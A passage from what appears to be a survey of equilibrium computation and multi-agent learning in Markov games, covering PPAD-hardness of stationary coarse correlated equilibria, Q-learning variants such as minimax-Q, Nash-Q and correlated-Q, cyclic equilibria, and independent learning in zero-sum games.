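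Exact equilibria are harder to compute with more players. With three players they may all be irrational, as we saw, and then no PPAD algorithm can output one. With four players, Hansen and Nie show that finding an exact equilibrium is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers is below a given integer. This is difficult because the sum can be so close to the integer that telling them apart may take a very large number of digits. Computing an approximate equilibrium avoids the problem and remains in PPAD for any number of players.

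Matrix games are easier than turn-based Markov games when a constant error is acceptable. A two-player matrix game with n actions has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes only about (log n)/ε² actions, so trying all such mixes takes about n^(log n) steps. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, proved that for some constant error this running time is essentially the best possible, if End of the Line requires nearly exponential time. An equally fast algorithm for two-player turn-based Markov games would solve every problem in PPAD in quasipolynomial time, which would contradict the same assumption.

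Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, extend Rubinstein's bound to every constant error below 1, for matrix games with payoffs between 0 and 1 and sufficiently many players. With an error of 1, any behaviour would count as an approximate equilibrium. They also note that 2026 preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's Claude report refutations of the corresponding time assumption for the satisfiability problem, but the speedups are too small to contradict the assumption about End of the Line.

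### From a circuit to a game

Farina and colleagues' proof encodes a circuit in a Markov game. It uses the PPAD-complete problem Pure-Circuit, in which every node of a circuit has the value 0, 1 or undecided. The circuit has three kinds of gate and may contain loops.

- NOT reverses a definite input.
- OR outputs 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. It copies a definite input to both outputs, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must be definite.

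Where these rules impose no condition, the output can have any value. One could leave every node undecided if there were only NOT and OR gates, but the PURIFY gate prevents this.

The game has one state for each node and two players, the controller and the matcher. Both choose 0 or 1 in every state. The matcher earns 1 when its action equals the controller's, and the controller earns 1 when the matcher plays 1. Only the controller's action affects the next state. Let p be the probability that the matcher plays 1 in a node's state. The node has value 0 if p is at most 1/4, has value 1 if p is at least 3/4, and is undecided otherwise.

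The discount factor is 1/16, so on the normalised scale the current reward has weight 15/16 and all future rewards together have weight 1/16. The controller's value from a node's state is therefore between 15p/16 and 15p/16 + 1/16. That value is at most 19/64 ≈ 0.297 for a node with value 0 and at least 45/64 ≈ 0.703 for a node with value 1, whatever happens elsewhere in the circuit.

In the state for a gate's output node, the controller chooses between the gate's input and a sink, a state that play never leaves and that gives the controller a fixed reward at each step.

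| Output of | Controller's action 0 leads to | Controller's action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input's state | a sink worth 0.5 |
| OR | a sink worth 0.328 | either input's state, equally likely |
| PURIFY, first output | a sink worth 0.695 | the input's state |
| PURIFY, second output | a sink worth 0.305 | the input's state |

In the NOT gate, if the input is 0, its state is worth at most 0.297 to the controller, so the controller prefers action 1 and the sink. The matcher does best by matching, so it also plays 1, and the output is 1. If the input is 1, its state is worth at least 0.703, so both players choose 0 and the output is 0.

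For OR, two inputs of 0 are worth at most 0.297 on average, which is less than the sink, but one input of 1 is enough to raise the average to at least 0.352, which is more.

For PURIFY, a definite input has a value either below both sinks' values or above both. For an undecided input, the first output is 0 if p is at most 2/3, and the second output is 1 if p is at least 1/3. Every p satisfies at least one of these conditions, so at least one output is definite.

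We still have to show that a perfect ε-CCE makes the players behave this way. The controller's action does not affect its current reward, only which state comes next. In every case above, the better next state is worth at least 1/256 more than the other. If the controller chose the worse one with probability above 1/16, it would gain more than 1/16 × 1/16 × 1/256 = 1/65,536 by always choosing the better one. So if ε is below 1/65,536, the controller must choose the better one with probability at least 15/16.

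Suppose that the controller plays 1 at least 15/16 of the time but the matcher does so at most 3/4 of the time. Then the matcher plays 0 while the controller plays 1 at least 3/16 of the time, and both play 0 at most 1/16 of the time. By always playing 1 in this state, the matcher would raise its probability of matching by at least 1/8. It may lose some coordination in later states by opting out, but the whole future has a weight of only 1/16. The net gain is at least 15/16 × 1/8 − 1/16 = 7/128, far more than ε allows. The same argument with 0 and 1 exchanged covers the other case.

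Every gate therefore works, and the node values solve the circuit. The game has about as many states as the circuit has nodes, so a polynomial-time algorithm for perfect stationary ε-CCEs would solve Pure-Circuit in polynomial time. This proof uses a discount factor of 1/16, but Farina and colleagues prove the result for any fixed γ from 1/16 up to 1.

If the circuit had no loops, one could compute the values of its nodes in order from the inputs, and an equilibrium of the game would be just as easy to find. Consider a single NOT gate that feeds its own input. Its state leads back to itself under action 0 and to a sink worth 0.5 under action 1. If the node had value 1, the controller would prefer action 0 and the matcher would follow, and if it had value 0, both would prefer action 1. Equilibrium therefore requires p = 1/2, which makes the state worth exactly 0.5. A large circuit contains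 many such loops, which can depend on one another.

### When correlation has nothing to act on

In a turn-based game, every stationary CCE is a Nash equilibrium. Only one player has a choice in each state, so a joint policy specifies only that player's action probabilities. The policy draws a new action at every visit, so there is nothing to correlate it with, and opting out of the signal is the same as changing one's own policy. Every hardness result for stationary Nash equilibria in turn-based games therefore also applies to stationary CCEs. The proofs from 2022 and 2025 used this equivalence.

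They left open whether CCEs are difficult in their own right or only because they coincide with Nash equilibria in these games. The game between the controller and the matcher resolves this question because its CCEs need not reduce to Nash equilibria. In the example with one NOT gate, suppose both players choose 1 with probability 0.5, both choose 0 with probability 0.4, and the controller chooses 1 while the matcher chooses 0 with probability 0.1. The players match 90 percent of the time, while a matcher who switched to a fixed action would match at most 60 percent of the time. The controller gets the same value whatever it does, so this is a CCE. If the players kept the same individual probabilities but chose independently, they would match only half the time. The matcher would then gain by always playing 1, so the independent version is not a Nash equilibrium.

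Farina and colleagues show that even if one player controls all transitions, computing a stationary CCE is hard once both players can affect rewards. Such games had also looked promising for fast algorithms, since earlier work had shown that when the collapse does occur in them, a learning method finds a stationary Nash equilibrium efficiently. The problem is also easy when the controller doesn't affect rewards, because one can find a CCE among the other players in every state and then solve the controller's single-player problem.

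The result also makes a simpler existence proof unlikely. In 1989 Sergiu Hart and David Schmeidler proved that matrix games have correlated equilibria by using linear programming duality instead of a fixed-point theorem. A similar proof for stationary CCEs, using duality and contractions, would imply that PPAD is contained in PLS, the class of problems solvable by a series of steps that each improve a score. Few researchers expect this containment to hold.

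Single-controller games become easy again if the players share one random draw at the start. The controller's policy determines the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The controller's reward is linear in these numbers, though not in its policy, and the possible numbers are those that satisfy certain linear constraints. Once the controller's policy is fixed, each other player's reward is linear in its own policy. All the players can therefore run standard low-regret methods. Drawing one past round at random and playing everyone's stationary policies from that round gives a CCE, by the same argument as for matrix games. But replacing the draw with average action probabilities in each state loses the correlation between actions in different states, and the resulting stationary policy need not be a CCE.

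### Equilibria on average and the PCP conjecture

The proof above requires an equilibrium from every state. If opting out only has to be unprofitable on average over the starting states, a gain from a few states may barely change the average. A constant permitted error therefore allows a small share of the gates to fail. Pure-Circuit is then no longer the right problem to reduce from, because its hardness proof assumes that all the gates work.

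Averaging causes another difficulty. A player who opts out gives up the signal in every state, so the matcher's losses in states where the two coordinate well can offset its gain in states where it fails to copy the controller. Farina and colleagues solve this by giving the controller a small bonus for mismatches, with a weight below 1/180. If the matcher's losses do offset its gain, the controller can collect more of the bonus by drawing its actions independently, so one of the two players gains by opting out.

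To deal with failed gates, both they and *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium* relied on the "PCP for PPAD" conjecture of Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein. Under this conjecture, as stated in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026), finding values that satisfy all but a small constant fraction of a Pure-Circuit's gates is still PPAD-hard. The conjecture is named after the PCP theorem, which implies that for many NP-hard problems, satisfying nearly all of the constraints is as hard as satisfying all of them. The conjecture isn't needed if the permitted error shrinks polynomially with the game's size, because even one failed gate then adds more error than is permitted.

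An OpenAI preprint, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) as "A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD", reports a proof of the conjecture. According to Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, the whole collection of 722 manuscripts was released on the night of October 6. Deng and colleagues note that the reduction is quasilinear, meaning that it makes a problem larger only by logarithmic factors. Therefore, if End of the Line takes nearly exponential time, so does satisfying most of the gates in a generalised circuit. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) and *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026), both also from October, still assume the conjecture.

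The table gives the complexity of finding an approximate CCE in a Markov game with known rewards and transitions. Polynomial time means polynomial in the numbers of states and joint actions and in 1/(1 − γ). In turn-based games, the results in the three rows for stationary equilibria also apply to Nash equilibria.

| Joint policy depends on | Equilibrium required | Complexity | What the result rests on |
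|---|---|---|---|
| state | from every state, small constant error | PPAD-complete | unconditional since 2022 |
| state | on average, error shrinking with the game's size | PPAD-complete | unconditional since 2022 |
| state | on average, small constant error | PPAD-complete if PCP for PPAD holds | PCP for PPAD, for which an OpenAI preprint of October 2026 reports a proof |
| state and step number | from every state, any constant error | polynomial time | backward induction |
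| whole history | from every state, any constant error | polynomial time | step-dependent policies are a special case |
| state and one shared draw at the start | on average, any constant error | polynomial time if one player controls all transitions | low-regret learning |

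## Learning equilibria through action values

All the methods so far need the rewards and transition probabilities as inputs. Players who don't know them can estimate action values from experience instead.

Q-learning estimates action values for a single player and stores them in a table. When the player takes action a in state s, receives reward r and reaches state s′, the algorithm moves the entry Q(s, a) a fraction α of the way towards r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the largest entry for s′. The table converges to the best achievable action values if the player keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate α shrinks at a suitable speed.

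With several players, the table needs an entry for every joint action a, because the reward and the next state depend on what everyone does. Player i's update is

Qᵢ(s, a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, a) + α [rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′)]

To find Vᵢ(s′), the player treats the entries for s′ as the payoffs of a matrix game, solves that game and takes its own payoff in the solution. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2003) presents the main methods in this form. The methods differ only in what counts as a solution.

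| Method | Vᵢ(s), the value of reaching state s |
|---|---|
| minimax-Q | max over x of min over b of Σ x(a) Q(s, a, b), where x is the player's mix and b the opponent's action |
| Nash-Q | player i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the game with payoffs Q₁(s, ·), …, Qₙ(s, ·) |
| friend-Q | max over joint actions a of Qᵢ(s, a) |
| foe-Q | the minimax-Q formula, applied to player i's own table |
| correlated-Q | Σ σ(a) Qᵢ(s, a), where σ is a correlated equilibrium of the same game as in Nash-Q |

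### Minimax-Q and the soccer experiment

Minimax-Q, from Littman's 1994 paper, is for two players with opposed rewards. Each update uses one random sample of Shapley's operator, because the next state occurs with its true probability. A shrinking learning rate averages out the randomness, and because the operator is a contraction, the table of action values converges to the correct values. Littman could not prove this in 1994, but he and Csaba Szepesvári proved it two years later.

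Littman tested the method on the four-by-five soccer game with γ = 0.9. He trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which kept no record of the opponent's actions. For each method, one learner trained against an opponent that moved at random and the other against a copy of itself. All four made a random move one time in five to explore.

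Littman then froze the policies and played each one for 100,000 steps against the random opponent, a simple hand-written policy, and a challenger, a new Q-learner trained only to beat that frozen policy. Against a frozen policy the challenger faces a single-player problem, which Q-learning can solve, so the match against the challenger comes close to measuring the equilibrium gap.

| Learning method | Trained against | Games won against random | Against hand-written | Against own challenger |
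|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimax-Q | random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| minimax-Q | minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The Q-learning policies never scored against their challengers because Q-learning always picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state. Every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence, since a challenger that has learned where the attacker will go can stand there and take the ball. A minimax-Q policy randomises its moves in states where a predictable move could be blocked, and no defender can block all of them at once.

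Against the hand-written policy, one Q-learner did the best of the four policies and the other did the worst. Littman attributes the good result to luck, because that learner's defence suited this opponent, and writes that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the two results. Without a minimax criterion, a policy's success depends heavily on its opponent. The caution of the minimax-Q policies also had a drawback. Against the random opponent, the minimax-Q policy trained against it completed 6,500 games, while the Q-learner with the same training completed 11,300 at about the same winning rate.

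Soccer is symmetric between the two players, so an optimal policy would win at least half of its completed games against any opponent. The minimax-Q policies fell short of this because they had not converged. Their tables have 760 × 25 = 19,000 entries, so a million steps allow only about 53 updates per entry on average, and fewer for boards that rarely came up in training. In his retrospective, Littman agrees that the opponent's large influence on what minimax-Q can learn is an important flaw. He prefers the guarantees of R-Max, a later method by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz. An R-Max learner builds a model of the game and assumes the largest possible reward wherever it has too little data, which leads it to explore unfamiliar states. In zero-sum games it plays near-optimally on all but a polynomial number of steps.

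### Nash-Q and values that jump

*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) extended the template to players with any rewards. Each player keeps a table of action values for every player, so it must observe everyone's actions and rewards. It updates these tables using a Nash equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are the tables' values at the next state.

Equilibrium payoffs can jump when action values change slightly. In the stationary equilibrium of the keep-or-send game, keeping and sending in state 1 are both worth 4 to player 1, but keeping is worth 4 to player 2 and sending is worth 6. If a small error raises player 1's estimate for keeping above that for sending, player 1 keeps and player 2's value is 4. If the error favors sending, player 2's value is 6. A tiny error in player 1's table can therefore change player 2's value by 2, so the update is not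 a contraction.

The convergence theorem for Nash-Q excludes such jumps by assumption. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents it, one of two conditions must hold for every matrix game that comes up during learning, and the players must always use the equilibrium it describes:

- the game has a global optimum, a joint action that gives every player its highest payoff; or
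- the game has a saddle point, an equilibrium in which no player is worse off if the others deviate.

At a global optimum, a player's payoff is the largest entry in its own table. At a saddle point, it is the player's max-min payoff, because the player cannot raise it alone and the others cannot lower it. Neither payoff can change by more than the largest change in any table entry, which restores the contraction.

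Shoham and colleagues call these conditions "quite restrictive". They apply to the intermediate tables as well as the final ones, so they are hard to check before learning starts. Natural examples are rare outside zero-sum games and games where all players receive the same reward. Even with the correct tables, players may need outside help to agree on one of several equilibria.

Nash-Q can still converge when the conditions don't hold. Hu and Wellman tested it on two grid games that violate them. It always converged in the game with a single set of equilibrium action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three sets.

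Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) report less favourable results in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*. They ran Nash-Q 100 times on a one-state game with two equilibria, and in 95 runs it oscillated or settled on something other than these equilibria. One equilibrium gives both players their highest reward, so the rewards have a global optimum. But the Q-tables need not have one, because the players update different entries at different times, with different estimates of future rewards.

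### Friend-or-foe-Q and correlated-Q

In *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (2001), Littman replaced the equilibrium calculation with an assumption that the other player is either a friend, who helps player i reach its best joint action (friend-Q), or a foe, who does player i as much harm as possible (foe-Q). Both updates are contractions, so they always converge, but friend-Q is sure to reach equilibrium values only when the game has a global optimum, and foe-Q only when it has a saddle point.

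The keep-or-send game has neither. If both players use friend-Q, both learn to send. Player 1 expects a value of 9 from state 1, because a friendly player 2 would keep the ball and let player 1 collect 3 per round, but player 1 actually gets 0. If both use foe-Q, both learn to keep. Player 1 then gets 4, which it can guarantee against any opponent, but it could have had 9 by sending. Zinkevich and colleagues report that neither method finds an equilibrium in any two-state game of this type.

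Correct action values do not always determine which actions the players should choose. In the one-state game of Prasad and colleagues, five joint actions give player 1 its top reward of 1, but only one is best for player 2. Friend-Q failed to reach an equilibrium in 40 of 100 runs.

Correlated-Q, which Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall published in 2003, uses a correlated equilibrium, so each update only requires solving linear programs. A matrix game usually has many correlated equilibria, and Greenwald and Hall proposed several rules for choosing one. Here uᵢ(σ) is player i's expected payoff under the joint action distribution σ.

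| Rule | Chooses the correlated equilibrium σ that maximises |
|---|---|
| utilitarian | the total payoff, Σ uᵢ(σ) |
| egalitarian | the payoff of the worst-off player, min over i of uᵢ(σ) |
| plutocratic | the payoff of the best-off player, max over i of uᵢ(σ) |
| dictatorial | the payoff of one chosen player, uₖ(σ) |

For the two drivers at the crossing, the egalitarian rule gives the fair traffic light, and the dictatorial rule always lets the chosen driver cross. Under the utilitarian rule, any light that lets exactly one driver go is equally good, because the total is always 3. This rule therefore needs a further rule to break ties. All the players have to use the same rules, or their tables will describe different equilibria.

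Shoham and colleagues report that correlated-Q converged in a number of experiments to equilibria that needed no correlation, but had no convergence proof. They also object that the players may not have access to the shared signal that the computed equilibrium requires.

### Why action values are not enough

In 2005 Zinkevich and colleagues proved that two games can have the same equilibrium action values but different equilibria, so no rule for turning action values into a stationary policy can be right for both games.

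The keep-or-send game shows how this happens. In its only stationary equilibrium, player 2 sends with probability 5/12, and the action values are as follows.

| Action | Worth to player 1 | Worth to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps | 4 | 4 |
| Player 1 sends | 4 | 6 |
| Player 2 keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Player 2 sends | 3 | 4 |

Now raise two of player 1's rewards by a quarter, so that it earns 0.25 instead of 0 when it sends and 3.25 instead of 3 when player 2 keeps. Best responses still go round in a circle, so both players must still randomise. Player 1 is indifferent in state 1 when

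0.25 + ¾V₁(2) = 4

which gives V₁(2) = 5, where it used to be 16/3. If player 2 keeps, player 1's action value is 3.25 + ¾ × 5 = 7, as before, and the other seven entries in the table do not change either. But V₁(2) is also the average of 7 and 3 under player 2's policy, or 7 − 4q, so player 2 must now send with probability q = 1/2.

The same table fits infinitely many games. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, if player 1's reward is 3q − 1.25 for sending and 3q + 1.75 when player 2 keeps, all eight entries stay the same and the equilibrium probability is q. A learner with perfect action values could not tell which q is right. If the players used 5/12 in the game whose equilibrium probability is 1/2, player 1 could gain about 0.13 from state 1 by always sending.

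The value that state 2 must have to keep player 1 indifferent in state 1 determines q. Player 2's entries cannot determine q, because player 2 is indifferent between its actions. The table contains this state value only with a reward already added to it. A learner that also stored state values would have V₁(2) = 5 and could solve 7 − 4q = 5. Zinkevich and colleagues mention this possibility in a footnote, but knew of no method at the time that used it.

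The update also fails to find the right action values in this game. Under all their selection rules, Nash-Q and correlated-Q pick the better action for the player who has a choice, as backward induction does, so the policies keep changing. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that value iteration started from zero values never converges to the equilibrium values of this game, whichever rule selects the equilibria.

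### Cyclic equilibria

Zinkevich and colleagues proposed using the cycling instead of treating it as a failure. A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players follow in order, one per step, before starting again. It is a cyclic equilibrium if no player can gain by deviating at any stage, given the values at the next stage. Which stationary policy the players follow depends only on the time step, unlike in a strategy that punishes past behaviour.

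To find a cycle, one runs value iteration for many steps and looks for an earlier set of values that nearly matches the last one. The policies in between form the cycle, and the players use them in reverse order because value iteration works backwards from the end of the game. If the two sets of values are k steps apart and differ by at most ε, no player can gain more than εγ/(1 − γᵏ) by deviating.

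In the keep-or-send game, value iteration from zero settles into a cycle of five stages.

| Stage | Player 1, if it has the ball | Player 2, if it has the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | keeps | sends |
| 2 | sends | sends |
| 3 | sends | keeps |
| 4 | keeps | keeps |
| 5 | keeps | keeps |

Once the cycle is under way, player 2 keeps the ball for three rounds and then sends it, and player 1 sends it straight back. Player 1 returns the ball because it will earn 3 in each of the next three rounds. Player 2 does not send the ball earlier because player 1 would then not return it at once. At the start of the three rounds, player 1's value is 9.10 and player 2's is 4.28. Both are higher than in the stationary equilibrium, where the values from state 2 are 5.33 and 4.

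Zinkevich and colleagues prove that with the utilitarian rule, this procedure finds an exact cyclic equilibrium in every two-state game of this type after finitely many steps. For general games they leave open how many steps it takes and how long the cycles can be.

They then tested value iteration on random games with γ = 0.75. The rewards were whole numbers from 0 to 99, and each joint action led to one randomly chosen next state. The turn-based games had two to five states and two to ten actions, with 1,000 games of each size. Value iteration reached a cycle of length 100 or less in 99.99 percent of them. Of the games in which it did not reach a stationary equilibrium, 48 percent had no deterministic stationary equilibrium, and the rest had one that value iteration did not find.

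Stationary equilibria were harder to find when players moved simultaneously, and failures became more common as the number of states grew. In 26 percent of the games with ten states and three actions per player, none of the eight update rules, which included friend, foe, Nash and correlated versions, reached a stationary equilibrium. The utilitarian rule still found a cyclic correlated equilibrium about 99 percent of the time. Only 100 games of each size were tested, all with deterministic transitions, so these percentages are at best a rough guide to other games.

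### Ways around the obstacle

Garrido-Merchán wrote in October 2026 that the impossibility result still stands. From this result and the PPAD-hardness of stationary CCEs, he concludes that dynamic programming has no counterpart in general-sum games played over many steps. That conclusion is too broad, since backward induction is dynamic programming and finds a time-dependent CCE in polynomial time. But the theorem does rule out recovering stationary equilibria from action values alone. Later methods store more information, aim for a different equilibrium, or give up stationary policies.

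Prasad and colleagues search for state values and policies together. They minimise

f(v, π) = Σᵢ Σₛ [vᵢ(s) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ | s) Q̄ᵢ(s, aᵢ)]

where Q̄ᵢ is computed from v, under the condition that no action is worth more than vᵢ(s). The minimum is zero, and a pair (v, π) reaches it exactly when π is a stationary Nash equilibrium. The function can also have local minima that are not equilibria, so plain gradient descent can get stuck. Prasad and colleagues use a different direction of descent and claim that it leads to a stationary equilibrium in every game whose policies all keep visiting every state.

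This claim fails in a slight variation of the keep-or-send game. The method makes an action more likely when the sum of all players' advantages from it is positive. Suppose player 1 always sends and player 2 always keeps. If player 2 sent instead, its advantage would be 0.5 and player 1's would be −5.25. The sum is negative, so the method makes player 2 even less likely to send. It also makes player 1 less likely to keep, so the players stay at these policies even though player 2 could gain by sending. A small chance that the ball goes astray ensures that play visits both states, without reversing either effect.

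In *Combining No-regret and Q-learning*, Kash, Sullins and Hofmann (2020) use a separate learner in each state that stores past regrets or rewards as well as the current action values. Each learner has access to the other player's current policy and updates against it. In the keep-or-send game, the average action values approached the equilibrium values under all six update rules they tried. Four of the rules still produced the wrong average policy, as one would expect if action values do not determine the policy.

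With the other two rules, both the average and the current policies converged, and player 1 reached the correct sending probability of 2/3. One was a version of multiplicative weights that counts the latest round several times. Counting it twice, as the theory for simpler games recommends, did not make the current policies converge, but counting it three times did. The other was a new rule that adds up only positive regrets. The paper's proof that this rule has vanishing regret is mistaken. With payoffs of 0 and 1, if the better of two actions alternates for half of a long run and then stays the same, the average regret ends near 0.18. Kash and colleagues prove convergence for single-player problems and some extensions of them, but not for Markov games.

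Changing the equilibrium concept can remove the jumps altogether. Zhang and Mazumdar (2025), in *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics*, study players who are cautious and slightly imprecise. Against an opponent who plays the mix y, such a player chooses x to maximise

min over p of [payoff of x against p + D(p, y)] − εν(x)

The minimum makes the player prepare for opponents who behave somewhat differently from y, and D limits how different they can be. The term εν(x) usually discourages extreme mixes, so small changes in payoffs no longer make the player switch completely from one action to another. If both effects are strong enough, each matrix game has exactly one equilibrium. When the payoffs change by at most δ, the equilibrium policies move by at most 2(√A₁ + √A₂)δ/α, where A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of actions and α measures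 the strength of the two effects.

The corresponding Q-learning update is therefore a contraction if γ is below a limit that depends on α. According to the abstract, learning converges in all infinite-horizon general-sum games, but for players with a given degree of caution and imprecision, the proof covers only discount factors below that limit. The players reach an equilibrium of the modified game, so a player who maximised only expected reward might still gain by deviating.

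*Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) instead assumes that one player commits to an action first and the other responds, and bounds the error after finitely many steps. This order of moves does not remove the cycles in turn-based games, because only one player chooses in each state and the leader-follower solution is again that player's better action. Value iteration on the keep-or-send game therefore produces the same five-stage cycle.

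Convergence is easier to obtain when the last step is known. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that Nash-Q converges in a finite-horizon setting if the rule for choosing equilibria gives values that vary continuously near the limiting matrix games. This condition holds, for example, when all equilibria of each limiting game have the same value. The tables for the last step do not depend on later estimates, so they converge first, and the tables for each earlier step can then converge in turn.

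*Value-Set Iteration* (2025) keeps, for each state, the whole set of value combinations that the players could still achieve, instead of the template's one number per player. It therefore avoids choosing an equilibrium during the calculation. Each round keeps only the combinations that some correlated recommendation can support, with promised future values taken from the next states' sets. These promises may depend on both the recommended and the actual actions, so the players can reward obedience and punish deviation. The method aims to compute the best correlated equilibrium of an endless game, and the resulting policy depends on the history of play.

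## Two opposed players who learn independently

Minimax-Q can learn the value of a zero-sum game, but each player has to see the other's actions. In independent learning, each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward. The players don't know the reward function or the transition probabilities, and they can't communicate. The main difficulty is that each player's environment keeps changing, because the opponent is learning too.

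In 2001 Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed two requirements for such a method. It should be convergent, meaning that the players approach an equilibrium if both use it. It should also be rational, meaning that a player who uses it approaches a best response if the opponent settles on a stationary policy. Minimax-Q is not rational, because it learns the same cautious policy however weak the opponent is.

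### Why simple learners go round in circles

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Let Row show heads with probability 1/2 + a and Column with probability 1/2 + b. Row's expected reward is 4ab, and the only equilibrium is a = b = 0. Suppose both players change their probabilities at the same time, each in the direction that raises its own reward, with a learning rate of 0.025:

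a ← a + 0.1b

b ← b − 0.1a

Each step increases a² + b² by exactly 1 percent, so the players circle the equilibrium and slowly move away from it. Starting from a = 0.1 and b = 0, the first lap takes 63 steps and ends about 0.137 from the equilibrium. Eventually each player's probability swings between 0 and 1.

The average policies come much closer to equilibrium. Until a player reaches a probability of 0 or 1, the net change in a is 0.1 times the sum of all the b's. This change cannot exceed 1, so after T steps the average of b is at most 10/T in absolute value. After the first lap, both averages are within 0.006 of the equilibrium. With a shrinking learning rate, the averages converge to equilibrium in every zero-sum matrix game.

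Averaging is less useful in a Markov game, because a player's value is not linear in its policy. In the earlier example with states A and B, averaging two policies that were both optimal from A lost a quarter of their value. A player could instead store all its past policies and draw one at random before play starts. The usual proof that this works requires low regret against any opponent. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021) point out in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent* that this is computationally hard to achieve in Markov games. Researchers have therefore looked for last-iterate convergence, in which the players' current policies approach equilibrium.

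### Unequal learning speeds

One remedy is to let one player learn much faster than the other. The fast player then stays close to a best response as the slow player improves its policy. Because of gradient domination, the slow player cannot get stuck at a poor policy that no small change improves.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that this works when players learn from complete episodes. After each episode, a player raises the probability of the actions it took in proportion to the episode's total reward. For a target error ε, the two learning rates are of order ε^10.5 and ε^6, so for ε = 0.1 one player learns about 30,000 times as fast as the other. In matching pennies with very small steps, this difference flattens the circle into a thin ellipse. The slow player's probability ends up within 0.003 of 1/2, while the fast player's can still swing between 0 and 1.

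The guarantee covers only the slow player, and only on average over the episodes. The number of episodes needed is polynomial in 1/ε, the size of the game, and a measure of how hard some states are to reach. To find a policy for the other player, the two have to repeat the process with their roles exchanged. They also have to agree beforehand on who learns slowly, which requires a little coordination that fully independent players don't have.

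Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, extend policy gradients to goals that are not sums of rewards. They subtract a small penalty that grows when a player concentrates its visits on a few states and actions. Each player then has exactly one best response, which changes smoothly with the opponent's policy. With this penalty, policy gradients reach an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in 1/ε, 1/(1 − γ) and the size of the game, if play can start in every state.

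### Optimistic steps

A second remedy, the optimistic step, changes the direction of each step by using twice the latest gradient minus the previous one. The player expects the gradient to keep changing as it just did. In matching pennies with the same learning rate of 0.025, a² + b² *shrinks* by about 1 percent per step in the long run, and the current policies spiral inwards.

Wei and colleagues run this method in every state of a Markov game. The matrix game in each state depends on the values of later states, so if those values change quickly, instability spreads from state to state. They therefore keep a separate estimate of each state's value, called a critic, and move it a smaller fraction of the way towards the latest result each round. For γ = 0.9, it moves the whole way in the first round but only about 2 percent of the way in round 1,000.

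Both players' policies converge, and neither player has a special role, but the proof requires very small steps. For a game the size of Littman's soccer with γ = 0.9, the learning rate can be at most about 10⁻⁸, and the error bound contains the fourth power of the learning rate's reciprocal, which is more than 10³¹. Players who learn from samples must also hold their policies fixed for a period while they estimate the gradients, then update simultaneously. To choose the length of these periods, they need to know how long play takes to get from one state to another.

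### Slow values and fast policies

Players can also combine slow value estimates with older, simpler learning rules such as fictitious play, in which each player keeps a running average of the opponent's past actions and plays a best response to it. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Fictitious play in zero-sum stochastic games*, give each player one such average per state and a table of action values that changes more slowly. The matrix game in each state therefore hardly changes while the averages adjust.

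The players update their tables separately, so their action values may not sum to zero during learning, and fictitious play can fail in games with mixed interests. The researchers prove that the sums of these values approach zero if play visits every state infinitely often, and that the players' beliefs about each other then converge to an equilibrium. The actions may keep changing, because each player always chooses a single best action. Sayin, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller*, prove that nearly the same rule also converges when all players share a reward and one of them controls the transitions.

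Fictitious play requires players to see each other's actions. Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, remove this requirement. A player keeps a table q(s, a) for its own actions only and a value estimate v(s), and chooses action a with probability π(a) proportional to exp(q(s, a)/τ). The temperature τ sets how much it randomises. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it updates

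q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α/π(a)) [r + γv(s′) − q(s, a)]

v(s) ← v(s) + β [Σ π(b) q(s, b) − v(s)]

Dividing by π(a) compensates for rare actions being updated less often. The rate β shrinks faster than α, so the values change more slowly than the action values. A player can follow these rules without knowing that the game is zero-sum, or even that there is an opponent.

The value estimates converge to the equilibrium values, and weighted averages of the policies converge to an equilibrium. The current policies have not been proved to converge and may keep cycling. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. In the paper's experiments, α = c^(−0.9) and β = 1/c after c visits to a state, so after a million visits the values still move a quarter as fast as the action values. With 5 states, 3 actions per player and γ = 0.6, the value estimates converged as predicted.

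### Regularisation

Regularisation gives each player a bonus for randomising, which pulls its policy inwards. The usual bonus is τ times the entropy of the policy, −Σ x(a) ln x(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. In matching pennies, this changes Row's step near the equilibrium to

a ← a + 0.1b − 0.1τa

and Column's in the same way. With τ = 0.1, a² + b² shrinks by about 1 percent per step.

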